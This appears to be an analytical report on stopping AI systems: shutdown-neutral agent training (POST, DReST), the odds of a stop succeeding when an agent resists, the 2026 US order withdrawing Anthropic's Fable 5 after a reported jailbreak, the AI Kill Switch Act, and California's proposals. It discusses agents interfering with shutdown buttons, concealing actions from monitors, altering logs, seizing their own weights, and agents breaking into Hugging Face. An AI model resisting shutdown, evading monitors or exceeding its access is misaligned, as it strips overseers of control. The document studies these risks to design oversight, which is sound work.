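An agent that maximises the average number of facts interferes with the button, because doing so yields an average of 8.5 facts, compared with 7.5 if it leaves the button alone. A neutral agent ignores the last column. It leaves the button alone, because that gives a better result whether shutdown comes early or late.

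The argument holds only if interfering with the button leaves the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time. Thornley notes that influencing the button usually takes resources. If it took none, both actions in the table would give the same results, 5 and 10 facts, and neutrality would give the agent no reason to choose one over the other. The agent might then interfere by chance. Thornley also asks for less than Soares and colleagues did, since Thornley's definition of the problem does not require an agent to repair a broken button or ensure that any agents it creates can be shut down.

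### Training results and the cost in performance

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward function for training agents towards POST. It gives less reward for trajectory lengths the agent has already chosen often, so the agent gets the most reward by varying the length while pursuing its goal well at each length.

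Thorstad describes later experiments by Cullen and colleagues in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. Moving onto a certain square delays shutdown. The researchers scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1 for neutrality between them. One that chooses the longer length 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. Usefulness is the amount an agent collects in coins as a share of the most it could collect for the length it chose, averaged over lengths. Agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both measures.

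Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects two, while a neutral agent delays it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. The neutral agent still gets a perfect usefulness score because it collects every coin available in the time it has. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one only 50.5 on average. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and doubts that developers should accept them without better evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

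The designers intended part of this loss. A hospital that wants to decide how long its purchasing agent runs does not want the agent to extend its own running time, even to place more orders. The hospital can also recover much of the loss by leaving the agent on. The loss is more worrying when staying on is part of the job. An agent that monitors patients overnight should guard against an accidental power failure, but a neutral agent may treat one as no worse than a full night's work. Its designers would have to provide backup power themselves or find a way to make the agent neutral only about stops that people order.

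The gridworld results show that training can produce the intended pattern of choices. They are weaker evidence about an agent with a bank login and hundreds of suppliers, which has many more ways to affect how long it runs. The gridworld agent also chooses between trajectory lengths that its designers defined. A real agent might start other programs that continue after it stops, and its designers would have to decide whether those count as part of the same trajectory.

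### An outside switch and a disposition to accept it

The hospital's ability to revoke its agent's logins depends on things outside the agent, such as the bank's software and the staff who know whom to call. Whether the agent will leave those arrangements alone depends on its training and goals. The chance that a stop succeeds is

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

where *a* is the chance that the agent accepts the stop, m₁ is the chance that the outside mechanism works if it does, and m₂ is the chance that the mechanism works if the agent resists. With *a* at 90%, m₁ at 99% and m₂ at 60%, a stop succeeds about 95% of the time. A perfect mechanism for cooperative agents would raise this only to 96%, while raising *a* to 99% would bring it to almost 99%.

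An ordinary drill with an agent that does not resist measures only m₁. Even after a hundred successful drills, the hospital would know little about how the agent would behave if it had more to gain by continuing, which is when Thornley expects a trained aversion to fail. To estimate m₂, the hospital would need tests in which people or software try to bypass the stop.

It is also not enough for an AI system to accept being stopped. The indifferent agent on the building site never resists anyone, but its machines keep running after someone presses the stop button.

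Soares and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on restraining a system that has a reason to resist, because a system more capable than its creators may get around limits they thought were secure. They would rather remove the reason to resist, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on resistance but have not reached a robust solution. An organisation that cannot verify whether its agent would resist being stopped therefore has to keep the means of stopping it out of the agent's reach. The hospital's purchasing agent, for example, should have no access to the accounts that control its permissions, even if that access would save staff time.

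## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A means of stopping an AI system is useful only if somebody is entitled and willing to use it. In many of the incidents Perez studied, a stop was available but nobody used it. Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a technology must answer four questions: what people can interrupt, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the evidence. The answers are easy for an escalator, but companies and governments spent much of 2026 arguing about them for an AI model with hundreds of millions of users.

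### Who could hold the power

The overseer is closest to the system, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that she be able to halt it. She can act within seconds, without persuading anyone who has not seen the problem. But her authority covers only her employer's use of the system. She may also hesitate to order a stop, because her manager will notice the disruption from a false alarm, while a fault she lets pass may never be discovered. An employer can reduce this hesitation by promising in writing not to punish stops made in good faith.

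The company that runs the model usually knows most about it and controls most of the switches. But it also earns money while the model runs and may pay for only part of the harm. Suppose holding a model back for a day costs its developer $10 million and its customers another $40 million. If a suspected fault is real, it will do $5 billion of damage, and courts will make the developer pay $200 million of that. The hold is worthwhile for society if the chance of a real fault is above 1% (the cost of the stop divided by the loss it would prevent, as before), but the developer gains by waiting until the chance reaches 5%. Making the developer pay for all the damage would lower its threshold to 0.2%. It would then stop too readily, because it would still ignore what a stop costs its customers.

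Infrastructure operators, such as cloud companies, can cut off a system whose developer refuses to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one existing tool, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. The article also mentions a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid authorisation. But an operator may know little about what its customers' software is doing, and it may have interests of its own. Amazon, whose report prompted the US government to act against Anthropic in June 2026, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also develops its own models.

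A regulator can force an unwilling company to stop, and may have intelligence that no company has. It can also act for people who are not the company's customers. But officials may misjudge a technology they know less well than its developer does, or use the power to punish a company they dislike. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Even honest officials have an incentive to order stops too readily, since the public will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent, while the harm from an unnecessary stop falls on other people.

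Courts are more independent, and both sides can present evidence to them, but court cases take time. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Agents under test had broken into Hugging Face about four months earlier. Perez finds that courts and agencies can stop systems once the harm is visible. They do much worse with small harms that accumulate, and with catastrophes that unfold before anyone can assemble a case.

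These weaknesses suggest an order of responsibility. The overseer or company would act first because it is fastest, a regulator would step in if the company refused, and a court would review what the regulator did. Infrastructure operators would mostly carry out orders, and would act on their own only when a customer is plainly breaking the law or the operator's terms.

### The US order against two Anthropic models

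On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew them for all users.

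Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had "jailbroken" the model, or found a way around its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

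The government's case was that Anthropic had refused to deal with a serious danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get a working cyberweapon past the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and imposed controls as a last resort when the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Another motive was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export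 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that if every such finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

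Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical question. In one case, Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have done little to hinder an attacker who could use one of the others. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

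But Anthropic ran those tests itself and showed Moussouris the report. On the Friday afternoon, officials had a warning from a credible company, which the developer dismissed, and perhaps evidence about Chinese access that the public cannot assess. This might have justified a pause of a day or two while an independent laboratory repeated the tests. The wait of about 18 days that most users faced is much harder to justify.

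The order also affected far more people than the reported danger required. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it could cut off foreign users only by cutting off everyone. The think tank CEPA points out that the order hurt cyber defenders, the people the restricted version was meant to help, and angered Europeans.

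The legal authority was uncertain too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), such letters are fairly common for chip exports to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every foreign country.

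The main legal question was whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. Under Commerce's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is an export to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or source code, and Commerce stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a program's compiled version, which the rules exclude from these controls. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but wants Congress to set standards and a process. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

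On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. According to the broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively.

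Restoring access to trusted users first was sensible, since it limited both the remaining risk and the disruption from the stop. However, Commerce imposed the order without publishing conditions for ending it. Anthropic had to find out in negotiations what would satisfy the government, and its customers could not tell whether to wait a few days or move to another model. Such a stop gives officials a lot of bargaining power. One person familiar with the episode described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

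Both sides agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In its statement, Anthropic accepted this power provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House on 23 July 2026 to require a kill switch for AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) notes that nothing requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene, and that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June.

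The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. A developer that only publishes its model's weights might therefore fall outside the bill, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release weights.

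Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for responding to evidence of a credible risk, including slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

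The bill defines four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
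- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

If the Secretary determines that such an incident "has occurred", the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report each order to Congress. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which the department must then verify.

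Officials could not use this emergency power until one of the four kinds of incident had happened, even if they had strong evidence that a model was about to cause $100 million of damage. Brad Carson, a supporter of the bill from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the power more broadly, saying it would let the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a credible risk triggers only the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring from companies.

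In other cases the threshold could be very low, because three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any damage. For example, a coding assistant that quietly changed its own safety settings in one office might qualify. Preventing an excessive order would then depend on the requirement that action be proportionate.

The bill also fits the two events that inspired it less well than its sponsors suggest. In June, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, but there is no public evidence that the model pursued a goal of its own or caused large losses, so the Secretary would probably have had no covered incident to act on. The July intrusion began during a test, so OpenAI could have claimed the exclusion for structured testing. The government could have replied that it ended when the agents reached the open internet. Either way, nobody knew for the first four days which company to order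 to stop.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. It makes sense to keep orders in force during an appeal, because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. But an order based on a mistake could last a week before the company got an answer, and the bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for orders.

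A company that breaks the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger penalty would quickly ruin it. For one that earns $50 billion a year, the penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue, and ignoring an order might be cheaper than obeying it. The bill therefore lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

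Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would use government kill switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the first question and part of the third. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), treats the switch itself as the danger. One version of this worry is reasonable, because a means of shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies use would be an obvious target for attackers. That risk is a stronger reason to protect the switch and maintain backups than to have no switch, since developers already need ways to take their own models offline.

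Congress has not passed the bill. By late November, Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass it in the session that ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

### California's change of course

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. In a statement that day, he promised a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology" and asked experts to help develop workable rules based on evidence (Governor of California,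 2024).

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutoff after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies in 2026. His executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The four experts are Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The UK government rejected such a switch in the same month.

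The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Newsom acted at state level mainly because the federal government had left AI regulation to the companies.

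Requiring a company to demonstrate that it can stop its model is better than only requiring it to have a switch, because the company can wrongly believe the switch works. Letting the company act first also makes sense, since it can usually choose a narrower measure than an official could. However, the state would need to define what counts as a refusal, because a company could keep the model running for a week by agreeing to investigate and asking for more evidence, without explicitly refusing.

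Under the recommendations, the state would also license AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies. In an emergency, officials need evidence from someone the developer did not choose. A staff member of the auditing organisation METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

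### What other laws leave out

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including laws, international agreements and companies' own policies. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop AI systems. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests one. The provision therefore has no effect if the agency does not know about a fault or does not want to act.

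None of the forty gives a complete account of how the organisations involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. If a developer shuts down a model without telling the hospitals that use it, staff may not have time to switch to a backup. If someone deletes the records, investigators may never find the fault. And if the law sets no conditions for restarting, a company can switch a faulty system back on, or officials can keep a repaired one off indefinitely.

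The Kill Switch Act would address the second problem directly by requiring companies to preserve weights and records. It would do less about coordination. Companies would have to notify users, but the bill does not specify how cloud companies or foreign authorities should help when copies of a system are running elsewhere. It also sets no conditions for restarting a system. In the June episode, by contrast, Commerce and Anthropic restored access in stages, even though no AI law set out how to do so.

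### False stops and missed stops

Making it easier to order a stop reduces missed stops, which leave a dangerous system running, but causes more false stops, which halt a system that was safe enough to leave running. The two errors therefore have to be weighed together.

In most of the incidents in Perez's study, nobody stopped the AI system, which is a reason to give more people the authority to intervene, especially against frauds, deepfakes and biased scores. The study provides little evidence on how readily officials should shut down a model with hundreds of millions of users, because it relies on a database of harms, which leaves out most systems that ran safely.

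The June order is the best-known candidate for a false stop. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety, and criticises the administration for choosing the "least answerable instrument it had". A false stop can also make later stops less likely. If companies learn that a report about a minor flaw can take a model offline for weeks, they may become reluctant to share such reports, and officials will then learn of the next serious flaw too late.

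A warning can justify a short stop but not a long one, because the cost grows with each day. In the earlier example, holding a model back costs $50 million a day and a real fault would do $5 billion of damage. A one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1%, but an 18-day stop costs $900 million, so the chance has to be above 18%. This is a strong argument for emergency orders that expire after a few days unless officials produce better evidence. The argument assumes that a short stop gives people enough time to test the warning, which will not be true of every fault.

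Narrower stops also require less evidence. For example, the hospital would need less evidence to hold its purchasing agent's orders for an hour than to shut down the whole system.

### Matching the evidence to the response

The evidence should therefore be stronger for broader and longer stops. One workable scheme would look like this:

| Evidence | Response | Who decides | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
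| One credible report that nobody has yet confirmed | Suspend the accounts involved and tighten the filters | The company | An independent test within a day or two |
| An independent test confirms a fault that enables serious harm beyond what other available systems allow | Disable the capability, or pause access for the users who pose the risk | The company, or a regulator if it refuses | Written reasons, and expiry after a week unless the regulator renews the order |
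| Serious harm is under way or imminent, or the system is evading control, and a narrower measure would not be enough | Suspend the system for everyone and move essential services to backups | The company, or a regulator if it does not act at once | Court review within days |
| The developer cannot or will not halt the system, or copies are running elsewhere | Cut off the accounts, servers or processors involved | A regulator, through infrastructure operators | Court review within days, and checks for remaining copies |

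Unlike the emergency power in the Kill Switch Act, this scheme would let a regulator act before an incident, but the regulator would have to give reasons and renew its orders.

For jailbreaks, the second row needs a measure of severity. Anthropic has proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far the jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. These criteria are sensible, and on Anthropic's evidence the June jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first. But a developer benefits from a low score, so somebody else should do the scoring when a stop depends on it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, could do this for the US government.

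Confirmed concealment by an AI system should be enough for a broad stop, even if nobody has found any damage. Perez warns that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. If an agent has altered its logs, those logs are weak evidence that it is safe, and waiting for ordinary proof of harm could mean waiting until the harm is done. The people deciding would need records that the agent could not change, such as a bank's own list of the agent's payments.

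The conditions for restarting should depend on the reason for the stop. If a confirmed fault caused it, the developer should show that an independent tester can no longer find the fault and that the repair has not created a worse one. If the evidence for the fault turns out to be wrong, the stop should end without a repair. Under this scheme, Amazon's report would have justified suspending the accounts involved on the Friday and tightening Fable 5's filters that same day. If independent testers had then confirmed over the weekend that other models could do the same things, the government would have had no grounds, on the published evidence, for a broader stop.
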